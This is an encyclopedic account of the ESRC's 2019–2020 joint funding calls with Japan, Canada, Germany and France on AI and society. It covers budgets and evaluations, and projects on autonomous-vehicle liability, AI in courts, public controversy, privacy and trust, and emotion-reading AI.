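# The Economic and Social Research Council's international calls on artificial intelligence and society, 2019–2020

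## How the three calls worked and what they funded

The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) is the United Kingdom's public funder of social science and one of the seven research councils within the public body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). In 2019 ESRC opened three calls for proposals jointly with agencies abroad, and all three funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) and society. The call with Japan funded six projects on AI and the one with Canada funded ten. The call with Germany, France and Canada was open to any subject in social science, and one of its thirteen projects was about AI. Researchers from the countries involved wrote each proposal together, and if it won, each country's agency paid that country's researchers.

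| Call | ESRC's partners abroad | Opened | Closed | Results public | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Japan call | Japan Science and Technology Agency | 8 May 2019 | 17 July 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 6, all on AI |
| Canada–UK initiative | Three Canadian federal agencies | 21 June 2019 | 12 September 2019 | 24 February 2020 | 10, all on AI |
| Open Research Area | French, German and Canadian agencies | 14 May 2019 | 11 September 2019 | 1 September 2020 | 13, one on AI |

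The funders thought AI researchers worked too little with other disciplines. Jennifer Rubin, then ESRC's executive chair, said in the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom collaborate on responsible artificial intelligence* (2020) that recent work had found too little collaboration between disciplines in the field, and that the spread of AI raised social and cultural questions that social scientists could help answer. The call with Japan went further. According to the summary of terms in RESEARCHconnect's *UKRI-JST Launch Joint Call on Artificial Intelligence and Society*, its funders wanted the social sciences, arts and humanities to become an integral part of developing AI systems. That would mean involving a sociologist or a lawyer, for example, while engineers could still change the design. It is unclear whether a three-year grant of a few hundred thousand pounds can bring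 this about.

### The call with Japan

The UK–Japan call grew out of diplomacy by the UK Science and Innovation Network, whose officers promote British research from posts abroad. In December 2017 the network arranged for ESRC's acting chief executive, Tony McEnery, to visit Japanese agencies and universities. Both sides named AI as a shared priority, and a workshop in Tokyo followed in September 2018. According to the network's *SIN Japan assists first ESRC-JST Joint Call for £3m on AI*, the reason for the effort was that British and Japanese scholars in the social sciences and humanities had produced only 430 joint papers in five years, though those papers had far more impact than the world average. Before the AI call, ESRC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), another of UKRI's councils, spent £2m on 49 small networking grants in all subjects.

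Their Japanese partner was the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (JST-RISTEX), the part of the Japan Science and Technology Agency that funds research on how society can best use new technology. JST-RISTEX placed the Japanese halves of the projects in its existing programme, Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE). JST's *About HITE R&D Focus Area* describes the programme's aim as a harmonious relationship between information technology and humanity, which projects would pursue by assessing technologies and proposing social systems that let people and technology "co-evolve". The programme covered law, ethics, employment, education and the design of technology itself, and it ended on 31 March 2024.

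HITE's supervisor, Jiro Kokuryo of Keio University, used the Japanese word *najimi*, meaning familiarity or natural fit, for the relationship HITE sought between people and technology. In UKRI's announcement of the awards, reproduced in WiredGov's *UK-Japanese projects to explore effects of AI on society and economy* (2020), he said he hoped the word would convey a Japanese inclination to see technology and people as companions rather than enemies. The standard is vague, but JST later judged the projects partly by what they had contributed to it.

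Each proposal needed a lead researcher in the UK and another in Japan, and had to address at least one of three themes:

- happiness, wellbeing and the individual
- the economy, skills, work and education
- transparency, responsibility, governance and ethics

A British team could ask for between £360,000 and £500,000, and a Japanese team for up to ¥30m. The funders expected to make five to seven awards and made six, on legal liability, AI in the courts, privacy and trust, emotion-reading AI, healthcare and housework.

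The Japanese budget of ¥180m covered exactly six teams at ¥30m each, but the British side needed a top-up. The funders' notice, preserved in ISBE's *Pre-call Announcement*, listed a UK budget of £2m, yet UKRI announced awards of £2.4m. Rosemberg and Brown (2025) explain the difference in *Evaluation of the Fund for International Collaboration (FIC)*. FIC, a UKRI fund for joint research with countries such as Japan, Canada and the United States, gave this call £2.08m, and £300,000 left unspent by another ESRC programme paid for the sixth project. JST contributed about £1.2m, around half the British share, but UKRI counted the two contributions as roughly equal because Japan pays for overheads out of a separate budget.

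### The initiative with Canada

Seven funders took part in the Canada–UK initiative. ESRC coordinated it and brought in AHRC, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Medical Research Council. The Canadian funders were the country's three federal research agencies: the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR). According to SSHRC's *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, every project had to combine at least two of three domains: the humanities and social sciences; medicine and biology; and the natural sciences, engineering, computing and mathematics.

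ESRC explained the Canada-UK call's requirements to applicants at a webinar in July 2019. According to its slides, *The Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019), the British and Canadian leads had to come from different domains, and interdisciplinarity was an essential selection criterion. The call was for "responsible AI", which the slides linked to research design. Projects should consider variables such as gender, racialised identity, socio-economic status and biological sex, so that the benefits of AI spread widely and its harms are contained. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, applicants had a week to respond to the reviews, and a panel met in December.

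These rules did not require projects to include any social science, since a biologist and an engineer already made up two domains, and the results reflect this. Of the ten projects in the Government of Canada's *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, six were mainly biomedical, computational or theoretical. They set out to build microrobots that dissect brain tissue and collect rare stem cells, raise alerts of disease outbreaks from news reports, speed up the search for new biomaterials, make genetic risk scores work for people of non-European ancestry, tailor treatment for neurodevelopmental disability, and develop a theory of the self that would cover both psychiatric patients and artificial agents. The division is not exact, because the outbreak project included bioethics and the risk-score project started from an inequity in healthcare. The four projects closest to ESRC's own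 field were on hiring, online abuse, transport for older people, and robots that comfort children during medical procedures.

The three published totals for the initiative, £8.2m, C$14m and "approximately C$5 million and £5 million", all describe the same money. A British team could claim up to £625,000 at full economic cost, which is everything a project costs the university, including overheads. The University of Cambridge's *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019) notes that UKRI paid 80 per cent of that, so the largest possible grant was £500,000 and the university had to find the other £125,000. Ten such grants make £5m. A Canadian team could receive C$173,333 a year for three years, or C$520,000, and ten of those grants make C$5.2m.

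The other two figures follow from currency conversion. UKRI's announcement, in WiredGov's *UK-Canadian projects to support the development of responsible artificial intelligence* (2020), values the ten projects at £8.2m. Subtracting the British £5m leaves £3.2m, which equals the Canadian C$5.2m at about C$1.63 to the pound. SSHRC's *Canadian Tri-agency Addendum* gives a total of roughly C$14m, which leaves C$8.8m for the British £5m, or C$1.76 to the pound. Rounding and a moving exchange rate explain the difference between the two rates. The Canadian grants were smaller partly because the Canadian agencies do not pay the salaries of lead researchers and their colleagues, whereas UKRI can.

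The same 80 per cent rule would also explain the Japanese total. If UKRI applied it there, a project at the £500,000 ceiling would receive £400,000, and six such grants would total £2.4m.

The four projects closest to social science would have received about £3.3m of the £8.2m if each got the maximum grant. That total is therefore a poor measure of how much the two countries spent on studying AI's effects on society. FIC funded both this initiative and the Japanese one, according to Rosemberg and Brown's list of its programmes.

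### The Open Research Area

The Open Research Area (ORA) is a recurring competition for joint projects in social science, not specifically for AI research. The partners in its sixth round, in 2019, were ESRC, SSHRC, France's Agence nationale de la recherche and Germany's Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG). The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a different body from JST, took part as an associate. Each proposal had to include teams from at least three of the four main partners' countries.

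DFG's *Final Report ORA VI* records 103 proposals, of which 95 were eligible. A panel in Bonn read the outlines in December 2019. The funders had hoped to pass about 50 to the next stage, but only 40 met the quality threshold. At least two outside reviewers then assessed each full proposal, and in June 2020 a panel of fourteen met, online because of the pandemic. It found more good proposals than the agencies could afford. British teams had asked for £16.5m against a budget of £5.5m, and French teams for €9.9m against €2m. Thirteen projects won funding, about one in seven of those eligible.

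One of the thirteen was *Shaping 21st Century AI*, a study of public controversies over AI with teams in all four countries. This account includes Germany and France only because of that project. The panel had no quota for AI and judged on scientific quality alone, so the project competed against proposals on unrelated subjects. The other winners, which UKRI lists with their lead researchers, cover subjects such as police accountability, food advertising and old maps.

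### Who judged the results

JST assessed its projects in written "post-evaluations" after they ended. Its report on the liability project, *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2024) (roughly, "HITE research and development area: project post-evaluation report"), dates from May 2024, two months after HITE closed. It gives an overall verdict, the reasons for it, and then a verdict on each criterion. JST's report of the same title (2024) on the healthcare project has the same structure and the same overall verdict, that the project had obtained "sufficient results". Because JST used the same words for two such different projects, the overall verdict is not very informative, and the detailed comments are more useful.

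JST was also evaluating work that it had chosen, funded and supervised through Kokuryo and HITE's advisers, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

UKRI announced three-year projects starting in January 2020, but Rosemberg and Brown give December 2021 as the end date for all six. According to JST, the Japanese halves of the liability and healthcare projects ran longer than three years, until September 2023 and December 2023 respectively.

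On the British side, UKRI commissioned the consultancy Technopolis in 2020 to evaluate FIC as a whole, and Rosemberg and Brown's final report appeared in January 2025. The fund had given £160m to 37 programmes, which made 571 grants in partnership with agencies from 26 countries. Among British participants who answered a survey, 59 per cent said their project would not have happened without FIC, and another 18 per cent said it would have gone ahead with fewer overseas partners or none. Because people have an obvious motive to say this about a fund that has paid them, the evaluators put a similar question to applicants whom FIC had turned down, and 60 per cent had not pursued their idea a year later. The similar figure makes the participants' answers more believable, though some rejected ideas may have been dropped because they were weak.

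Participants also reported that 81 per cent of finished projects had fully achieved their objectives. There is no such check on this figure, and only 14 per cent of the people approached for the final round of surveys replied.

Rosemberg and Brown write more about relations between agencies than about the AI projects' findings, because the fund's purpose was to build such relations. The Japanese call, run with ESRC, was JST-RISTEX's first international joint call. JST-RISTEX's programme lead told the evaluators of a wish to explore more joint calls with the UK, but they rated the partnership's future "Low/Uncertain". JST works to regular funding cycles and needs its partners to commit money at set times. ESRC could not support the relationship from its core budget, so it could not make those commitments.

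Canada received a higher rating, "Medium/Likely". That rating concerns CIHR, the health agency, and is based on programmes in diabetes and neuroscience as well as AI. The evaluators count 20 publications from the diabetes programme and 28 from the neuroscience programme, but give no count for the AI initiative. They report that FIC's spending deadlines clashed with Canadian timetables and left less time to advertise calls and assess proposals. The AI initiative's timetable supports this. Applicants had twelve weeks from launch to deadline, during which they had to find a partner in another country and another discipline, and the funders allowed five weeks for eligibility checks and peer review.

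### The funding that followed

In 2022 the government announced that FIC would not continue and created the *International Science Partnerships Fund (ISPF)*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) manages. Within the UK, UKRI funded Responsible AI UK, a national programme whose *Keystone Projects* call (2023) offered £10m in awards of £2m to £3.5m, several times the size of the 2019 grants. Cooperation with JST resumed under the engineering council, EPSRC. UKRI's *Japan-UK joint call for collaborations in advancing human-centred AI* offered to fund up to four five-year projects, with up to £1.5m and ¥280m for each. The deadline was 22 May 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *EPSRC Japan-UK joint call for collaborations in advancing human-centred AI*. The humanities council, AHRC, took over the lead on cooperation with Canada, and in July 2025 it announced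 a "sandpit" with SSHRC for 60 people from the UK, Canada and the United States. A sandpit is a workshop where researchers form teams and devise projects. UKRI's *Pre announcement artificial intelligence humanities sandpits Canada UK and US* (2025) planned up to four grants and set a closing date of 31 October 2025, so the resulting projects were unlikely to begin before 2026.

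## Governance: legal liability, AI in the courts and public controversy

Three of the seventeen AI projects were mainly about how societies should govern AI. Two belonged to the UK–Japan call, one on liability for accidents that people and machines cause together and the other on whether software could predict or even make a court's decisions. The third was Shaping AI, the Open Research Area project on public controversies.

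### Liability for accidents with autonomous machines

A self-driving car may have a person in the driver's seat who watches the road, ready to take over. If the car fails to recognise a pedestrian and the person reacts too late to prevent the pedestrian's death, a court applying fault-based law looks for someone who could and should have acted differently. The obvious candidates are the person in the seat and the company that designed the car. Phillip Morgan of Cardiff University's School of Psychology and Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, led a project on why blaming either is unsatisfactory and what the alternatives might be.

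In their final report to JST, Inatani and his colleagues argue that holding either users or developers responsible demands the impossible. A machine affects its user's attention and sense of control without the user noticing, so a court cannot reasonably expect the user to resist. Developers cannot foresee all of a modern system's effects on its users. If courts punish either group, people may stop building or using machines that would have done more good than harm.

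One of the project's experiments, on people's tendency to miss things that appear only rarely (the low-prevalence effect), supports the point about users. The researchers concluded that the better a machine performs, the harder it is for a person to manage the risks that remain. A very good self-driving car fails so seldom that the person watching it is badly prepared when it does. A law that made this person responsible for catching the car's mistakes would therefore become less effective as cars improved.

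The argument is most convincing for criminal law, the subject of several of Inatani's papers. In civil law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product without having been careless, and insurance can pay the victim regardless of who was at fault. But compensating the victim doesn't settle whether anyone deserves punishment.

The project started from the idea of a "multi-species society". Anthropologists use "multispecies" for research on how humans and other living things shape the world together, and Inatani's team extended the term to autonomous machines. The team thinks people and machines influence each other too much for legal theory to treat them, as it normally does, as an independent person who acts and a thing that the person uses.

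Hirofumi Katsuno of Doshisha University and Daniel White of Cambridge studied this influence among owners of Japanese companion robots, and their fieldwork included a memorial service for robot pets. They found that owners enjoyed blurring the line between machine and living thing. But Katsuno pointed out that manufacturers design such robots to produce these feelings, often as part of a market strategy, so his description of them elsewhere as a new "companion species" may be too generous.

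The team wanted "agile governance" for such a society. Legislators would watch how a machine affects people and reassess its risks and benefits as evidence came in, without deciding in advance what the ideal relationship between people and machines is. They would revise the technology, regulations, sanctions and liability rules together. After the fatal crash, for example, they might change how the car alerts its user as well as who pays.

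Inatani's team contrasted this with the European Union's approach, which they think builds law around an idealised human being. Their example was the data protection rule that aims to keep automated decisions under human supervision. European collaborators found the proposal reasonably persuasive but had reservations about how well it fits their countries' legal theories.

The idea has been influential in Japan. Inatani sat on a study group of the economy ministry that published three reports called *Governance Innovation*, and the project's papers supplied part of their theory. The third report, on agile governance, cites one of these papers as a basis for its liability rules. Japan's Digital Agency then adopted agile governance as one of its principles. It is less clear how much of this the project caused, since Inatani helped write the reports that used his work. JST's evaluators credit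 the project with proposing agile governance, whereas the team says that the ministry's reports proposed it and the project contributed to the theory behind it.

The evaluators' overall verdict was "sufficient results", but when they assessed the results specifically, they found only "a certain level", because the mathematical models and the concrete legal proposals were unfinished. The team had planned to use game theory to model how people, machines and laws settle into stable patterns of belief and behaviour. The pandemic kept participants out of the driving simulators that were meant to supply data, and the team got only as far as trial simulations. One of these included a variable for how much unintended behaviour people will tolerate from a machine. The models could not predict what a change in the law would do.

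JST also warned that agile governance might lead developers to take fewer precautions if they expect to be able to fix problems after an accident. Companies' secrecy about their algorithms makes this hard to detect. This seems the most serious objection, because people would be harmed before developers fixed anything. Liability rules are the usual way to make developers careful beforehand, but the team had not finished its work on them.

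### Whom people blame for a crash

The British and Japanese researchers also compared how people in the two countries react to self-driving car accidents. According to the final report to JST, British participants traced an accident to a few fairly clear causes and assigned relatively little blame in total. Japanese participants included less obvious causes and assigned more blame. The team linked this to earlier findings of more analytic and individualist thinking in the West and more holistic and relational thinking in the East. They concluded that the two publics may see the world in fundamentally different ways, and that Japanese people may judge too harshly in hindsight.

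The report gives no sample sizes or scores for this comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown. A later joint experiment gives some reason for doubt. Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (2026), tested reactions to a cyber attack on a self-driving car and found a "largely similar" pattern in the UK and Japan. The questions in the two studies differed, and people in the two countries could disagree about ordinary crashes while agreeing about hacking, but a fundamental difference in worldview should have shown up in both studies.

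In the first of the 2026 experiments, 163 British participants read a review that rated a car's cyber security as low, medium or high and also rated nine other features. They then watched an animation of the car following and overtaking a bus until its dashboard malfunctioned. The researchers told them that this was a cyber attack and that the company had responded either well or badly.

Average trust in the car fell from 80 to 34 on a scale of 0 to 100. Trust in the company afterwards averaged between 44 and 54 in the groups that heard of a good response, and between 16 and 21 in the others. People who heard of a bad response were also more inclined to call the company the main culprit, though this effect was much smaller. The security rating made no significant difference to either result. Participants may have overlooked one rating among ten, so the experiment does not show that the public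 does not care about preparation.

Other experiments compared how people judge human drivers and self-driving cars. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues asked 206 people to judge 18 imagined traffic incidents, with either a human or an autonomous system driving, and reported a double standard in *The Blame Game*. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), by Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, examined drivers who bend the rules for a good reason, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. When the manoeuvre was illegal, participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver and trusted it less. When it was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

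The project's Osaka group found the opposite in a game. Each player could demand a large reward or give way, and the researchers rigged the game so that the participant always lost. According to the final report to JST, participants blamed a human opponent more than a robot or a computer. The researchers attribute this to people not having expected a machine to be generous. Expectations could explain the driving results too, since people tend to expect more of self-driving cars than of human drivers. If so, public blame mostly reflects disappointment, and lawmakers should be careful about using it to decide who should be liable.

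### Predicting and automating court decisions

Simon Deakin, a labour lawyer at Cambridge, and Mihoko Sumida, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, led a project on how far software could do a judge's work and where automation should stop. Their main test used *forum non conveniens*, the doctrine that a court may decline a case if a court in another country is better placed to hear it. For example, if someone sues a Californian company in Tokyo over an accident in California, the company might ask the Japanese court to dismiss the case because the witnesses and evidence are in California.

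The team chose this doctrine because many countries have some version of it, so it could compare rulings across languages and legal systems. According to the project's final report to JST, the team collected 215 rulings from Japan, 776 from the UK and 1,597 from the United States. Keisuke Takeshita, a specialist in private international law, and Ludwig Bull of the London company Court Correct chose 20 items to record about each ruling, including the outcome, the location of the evidence and the burden on each party.

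The researchers first coded 77 Japanese rulings by hand and fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome. The defendant's burden of fighting the case in Japan had the largest weight (−1.50), and the plaintiff's burden of suing abroad had a large weight in the opposite direction (1.25). Both results make legal sense. However, 77 rulings are few for estimating 18 weights, and the report gives no score for rulings that were not used to fit the model, so it does not show that the model could predict a new case.

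The researchers then tested whether a language model could take over the coding. They gave 20 judgments from each country to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked it eight questions about each judgment, such as which country's law the judge applied and whether a parallel case was under way abroad. They compared its answers with those of one human annotator. The test measured reading comprehension, since GPT-4 was reading finished judgments and one of the questions was whether the judge had accepted the argument for dismissal, but JST's evaluators describe it as a comparison of predictions by people and a language model.

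GPT-4 agreed well with the annotator on some questions, but did poorly at classifying a burden as heavy, medium or light and at identifying which country the evidence was in. Its score for Japan on whether the judge had recognised a state interest was meaningless, because Japanese judges do not consider that factor and the answer was always no. Because there was only one annotator, the experiment could not show how often two lawyers would disagree about what counts as a heavy burden, and some of the model's errors may have been differences of opinion. The team called the experiment small and preliminary, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its weaknesses here are little evidence of how current models would perform.

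The method could be useful even if it never predicts anything. Kazuhiko Yamamoto, who led the drafting of the Japanese rule, noted that the rule lets each judge decide how to weigh the factors, and that opponents had objected to it as unpredictable. Automated coding of many rulings would show whether judges weigh the factors differently. Lawyers could then see which arguments tend to matter, and legislators could see whether the rule needs changing.

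The project came closer to prediction in its work on Japanese civil disputes. With Hiroaki Yamada of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who had a separate JST grant, the team built a dataset of 3,477 judgments covering 7,978 alleged wrongs, which 41 legal experts annotated. The cases were mainly about defamation and invasion of privacy, and the team was most interested in anonymous abuse on social media. The researchers trained models to predict the court's decision and pick out the grounds for it, then analysed the cases that every model got wrong.

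The hope is that people could find out cheaply how a court would probably decide, which would help most where lawyers are scarce. But Wataru Murata, a former judge, pointed out that about 40 per cent of disputes in Japanese courts settle, and researchers have little data on those. Disputes that settle probably differ from those that reach judgment, so a model trained on judgments could mislead the people who most want to avoid a trial.

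#### What should remain with the judge

Members of the project disagreed about how much of law a computer could handle. Mikiharu Noma of Hitotsubashi and Joichi Ito of the Chiba Institute of Technology saw law, like accounting, as a language for turning agreements and obligations into code. They proposed a governance system combining AI with blockchains.

Felix Steffek, Deakin's colleague at Cambridge, was more cautious. He started from the interests of the people a decision affects, and saw risks of bias, error and lack of transparency. He argued that if a judge uses AI to draft a ruling, a person should check the draft more closely the more the result matters to the parties, the likelier the AI is to be wrong, and the less control the parties have over the process and its effects. By this reasoning, a mediator's proposal that both sides can refuse needs less checking than a binding judgment.

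Murata thought a judge should check the AI's draft carefully, however low the risk of error. Because a judgment has to persuade the losing side through its reasons, he also wanted judges to explain how they had used AI and to let the parties respond to what it produced. For binding judgments, Murata's position seems better, because a judge who has only skimmed the reasoning cannot really vouch for it, but AI would then save courts much less time.

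#### Scenarios for labour law

The team also tried to imagine how AI would change employment disputes between 2030 and 2040. They used horizon scanning, in which participants gather early signs of change and combine them into possible futures. Two workshops in Tokyo in early 2020 had 23 and 29 participants, and one in Cambridge in March 2023 had 32. The participants included lawyers, AI researchers, managers and trade unionists.

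The researchers turned the scenarios into two short animations, one from each country, and surveyed 1,200 people in Japan who had watched the Japanese one. They did not have the time or money to run the survey in Britain. The workshops took place before and after both the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT, which the team considered an advantage. The timing is also a weakness, because any difference between the Japanese and British scenarios could be due to the three years between them.

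JST's overall verdict, "a certain level of results", was weaker than its verdict on the liability project. The team had promised policy recommendations and an ethical guide to AI in dispute resolution, but finished neither. The evaluators thought many of the results had got no further than useful discussion and approval from other lawyers. They also asked whether people in a dispute would accept a quick automated decision, since some need time to come to terms with what has happened to them. They thought the project had left the question of where automation should stop to future research. The criticism is fair, although other researchers can build on the dataset.

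### Who shapes the debate about AI

Agile governance depends on people continuing to debate machines and change the rules for them. Shaping AI examined who influences that debate. Its four national teams studied debates in the media, policy and research from 2012 onwards. The summary of results in DFG's *Shaping 21st Century AI. Controversies and Closure in Media, Policy, and Research* calls this period the formative decade of twenty-first-century AI.

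In the sociology of science, a controversy is an unsettled public dispute about knowledge or technology, and "closure" is the point at which people stop disputing it. The project called AI a "super-controversy" because critics connect technical claims with troubles in particular places and with structural problems such as discrimination or corporate power. For example, a dispute about facial recognition might begin with the accuracy of the software, move to a person whom the police wrongly stopped, and end with racism in policing. An argument about accuracy alone would miss most of people's objections.

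The researchers also held workshops in all four countries, where experts, policymakers and members of civil society groups discussed AI and its effects. The workshops added views that might not appear in newspapers or government documents, but they also made the researchers participants in the debate they were studying. This may affect how they judge who has too much influence over that debate.

The project reported three trends:

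- Early discussion was mostly about economics. Media and policy documents presented AI as necessary and beneficial, and journalists often covered it as a business opportunity instead of something people disagreed about.
- A second discussion then developed in policy and civil society about AI's effects on society. It concentrated on particular uses, such as facial recognition and predictive analytics in the public sector.
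- When generative AI became prominent, towards the end of the study, technology companies began to use the language of controversy strategically. They presented themselves as central to AI's role in society, even when the subject was criticism of AI.

The German team's publications mostly concern the first two trends. *Talking AI into Being* (2022) examined the narratives in national AI strategies. *Situating AI policy* (2024) dealt with the controversies that the media cover and how AI comes to seem normal, and *Strong and weak AI narratives* (2025) set out a framework for analysing stories about AI. DFG also lists a public dataset on German AI policy and a special issue of the journal *Big Data & Society* on AI controversies, edited by project members.

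The third trend is the most interesting and has the least support. Companies do talk about the dangers of their own products. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But "strategically" is a claim about motives, and executives who were sincerely worried would have signed too. It would be more informative to see whether companies support rules that would cost them money, and keep supporting them once legislators start drafting.

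The summary also warns that critics in activism, journalism and universities could become even more marginal as a result. Researchers could test this prediction by counting how often news reports on AI risk quoted independent critics and company executives before and after ChatGPT, but the summary includes no such count. Companies have plausibly gained influence over the debate about AI's risks, but the project has not shown that they did so on purpose or that their critics have lost influence.

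## Trust: privacy, emotion-reading AI and healthcare

Public debate can change how much people trust AI without changing the AI itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person trusted. The distinction also applies to machines. A patient who believes a symptom-checking app trusts it, but the app is trustworthy only if its advice is good and its owner handles the patient's data properly. Increasing people's trust in AI is therefore useful only if the AI is trustworthy.

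The PATH-AI and Emotional AI in Cities projects mostly studied trust, and did so by asking people how they felt about various technologies. A healthcare project at Oxford and Osaka also studied trust, but tried to give patients some influence over whether medical AI would deserve it. Only one team built a system, a robot for children in hospital, and set out to test whether it worked.

### Privacy, agency and trust in Britain and Japan

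David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute and Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN, Japan's largest research institute, led PATH-AI, which compared what privacy, agency and trust mean in Britain and Japan. Agency here means a person's ability to act on their own intentions and choose how to live. The British team published its first results in *Privacy, agency and trust in human-AI ecosystems* (Wright, Leslie and colleagues, 2021).

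The team worried that a small group of European and North American experts writes most international guidance on AI ethics and assumes that values such as privacy mean the same everywhere. Wright and colleagues trace the usual British idea of privacy to liberal philosophy, which treats it as a right to be left alone or to control one's own data. They argue that people in Japan have tended to see privacy as dependent on their surroundings and relationships, and so on how much of it other people allow them. Japanese also has no exact word for "agency".

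They warn against turning this into a contrast between East and West. Japan's data protection law has moved closer to Europe's, and some Western scholars also understand privacy through relationships. Their view is more careful than the liability project's suggestion that the two publics may see the world in fundamentally different ways.

Their more unusual account of trust draws on the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, who called Japan a low-trust culture because strict social constraints leave people little real choice about how to behave. People in a busy Tokyo bar often leave a wallet or phone on the table to keep their seat, but on this view they are relying on those constraints more than on trust. You only need to trust someone who is free to let you down. By this reasoning, an AI system that watches employees all day might make them more reliable, but their employer would be controlling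 them instead of trusting them.

#### What people said about health technology

The pandemic began just as the project did, so the team asked about contact-tracing apps, online symptom checkers and robots that keep older people company and remind them to take their medicine. Between April and August 2021 the British researchers interviewed 26 members of the public and 17 experts. In Japan a market research company surveyed 501 people and passed 26 sets of answers to the British team. Another 23 Japanese experts filled in a longer questionnaire, and three of them also gave interviews. (The published total of 95 participants seems to count those three twice.)

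Many British interviewees trusted the National Health Service (NHS) but doubted its technical ability. They thought technology companies were competent but self-interested. Asking whether someone trusts an organisation is therefore not very informative without also asking what they trust it to do.

Installing an app is not good evidence of trust either. Many British interviewees distrusted the government's handling of the pandemic but were willing to install its contact-tracing app for the greater good. One compared installing it to jumping through a hoop to live normally. Some Japanese respondents mentioned civic or patriotic duty, or what people around them were doing.

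Japanese and British respondents differed most clearly over care robots. About 90 per cent of the Japanese respondents thought they were a good idea and none disliked them, while the British respondents were divided and some found the idea repulsive. However, few of the Japanese respondents had heard of such robots or used one. They also mostly answered in writing, whereas a British interviewer could ask follow-up questions and draw out doubts. Neither sample was random, and the researchers said the results would be hard to generalise.

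People in Britain and Japan also had different fears. In Britain, they worried that badly designed technology would hurt people, and that companies would use symptom checkers to collect health data and covertly privatise part of the NHS. Many in Japan worried that technology would work too well and escape control, or that the country would fall behind its competitors. In both countries, people felt that governments and companies knew a lot about them and disclosed little in return.

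More privacy does not always make a system better, as the contact-tracing apps show. Both governments first planned to store users' data centrally, then adopted a design by Google and Apple that kept anonymised data on each phone. This was safer for users but less useful to health officials trying to follow an outbreak. Experts in both countries saw this as a trade-off between privacy and effectiveness, and complained that nobody had properly debated it in public.

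#### The personal AI agent

Nakagawa's main proposal was a "personal AI agent", which JST's *PATH-AI* describes as software that would manage the conditions on which companies may use a person's data. A user could state their preferences once and let the agent accept or refuse each request, instead of clicking through terms that hardly anyone reads. The team also considered letting agents act for children and for older people who cannot manage their own data, and handle the data people leave when they die.

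This would solve the problem that few people have time to give informed consent to every service they use. But users would have to trust the agent, which would hold more data about them than most of the companies it dealt with. Someone would have to check that it followed its user's wishes, especially after the user's death.

JST evaluated PATH-AI in May 2023, a year before the other Japanese projects, and gave it the same overall verdict, "sufficient results". The evaluators particularly liked the work on the personal agent and the team's treatment of trustworthiness as separate from trust. They noted that the research had reached government bodies, including the communications ministry's council on AI and its study group on the metaverse.

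The evaluators were less satisfied with how the parts fitted together. The Japanese team had worked on twelve topics, from AI in triage to AI in court, and the results remained largely separate. The project's title referred to achieving privacy, agency and trust across cultures, but the evaluators found no clear conclusion about how to do this. They also wanted a checklist that developers could use to assess their own systems. The British team had planned to pilot a method for people from different cultures to design rules for AI together, yet JST was still asking for closer joint work on international governance when the project ended. PATH-AI produced a detailed proposal for one kind of software, but not the shared framework it had sought.

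### Emotion-reading AI

Andrew McStay of Bangor University and Peter Mantello of Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University led Emotional AI in Cities. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024), a paper by McStay's team, defines "emotional AI" as technology that reads and reacts to people's feelings through text, voice, cameras or sensors on the body. Examples include a car that watches its driver's face and a toy that responds to a child's tone of voice. The definition also covers social media platforms that work out a user's mood from what they read and post.

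Scientists disagree about whether some kinds of emotion-reading AI can work. Many systems that read faces rely on the idea, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, that a few basic emotions have the same facial expressions everywhere. Critics such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett reply that expressions vary with the person, the culture and the situation. People scowl when concentrating as well as when angry, and smile to be polite. Voices are ambiguous too, since someone may speak loudly because they are angry, excited or on a bad line.

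If the critics are right, better cameras and microphones will not solve the problem, because a system could measure every movement of a face correctly and still be wrong about the feeling behind it. It might work in a narrow setting where its designers have compared its output with what people say they feel, but that would not justify using it on strangers in a railway station.

#### What the British public feared

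Bakir and colleagues doubt the accuracy of emotion-reading AI and the premise behind it, but they studied manipulation, which they define as undermining people's freedom to make up their own minds. In 2021 they held ten online focus groups with 46 people: three groups of adults under 35, three of people over 65, two of disabled people and two of people from ethnic minorities.

Because most people know little about emotional AI, the researchers used design fiction, in which participants explore an imagined world that contains the technology. A moderator led each group through a story about everyday life. In one scene, the main character considers buying a toy dinosaur that reacts to a child's speech and facial expressions and gives the parents advice. Participants decided whether to buy it, then read a five-star review and a one-star review that raised concerns about the data. Other scenes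 included a bus station with a surveillance sensor and a hire car that monitored its driver.

Participants saw some benefits, such as more enjoyable toys and content more relevant to them. Their fears of manipulation centred on the toy and on social media, and varied little between the groups. They worried as much about the toy's effect on parents as about its effect on children. One man suspected that the toy would look for signs that a child was struggling in order to sell the parents another product, and a woman thought its reports could make people feel like bad parents.

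The results for social media are harder to interpret. In that scene, the main character sees a video of the broadcaster David Attenborough with a dancing polar bear, which turns out to be a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. In one version, clicking on it leads to a stream of conspiracy theories. Much of the discussion was about relatives who had refused vaccines or believed false stories, but people could have the same fears about a platform that did not read their emotions. In one group, the moderator also asked whether profiling people's feelings as well as their likes made things "worse", which may have encouraged a negative answer.

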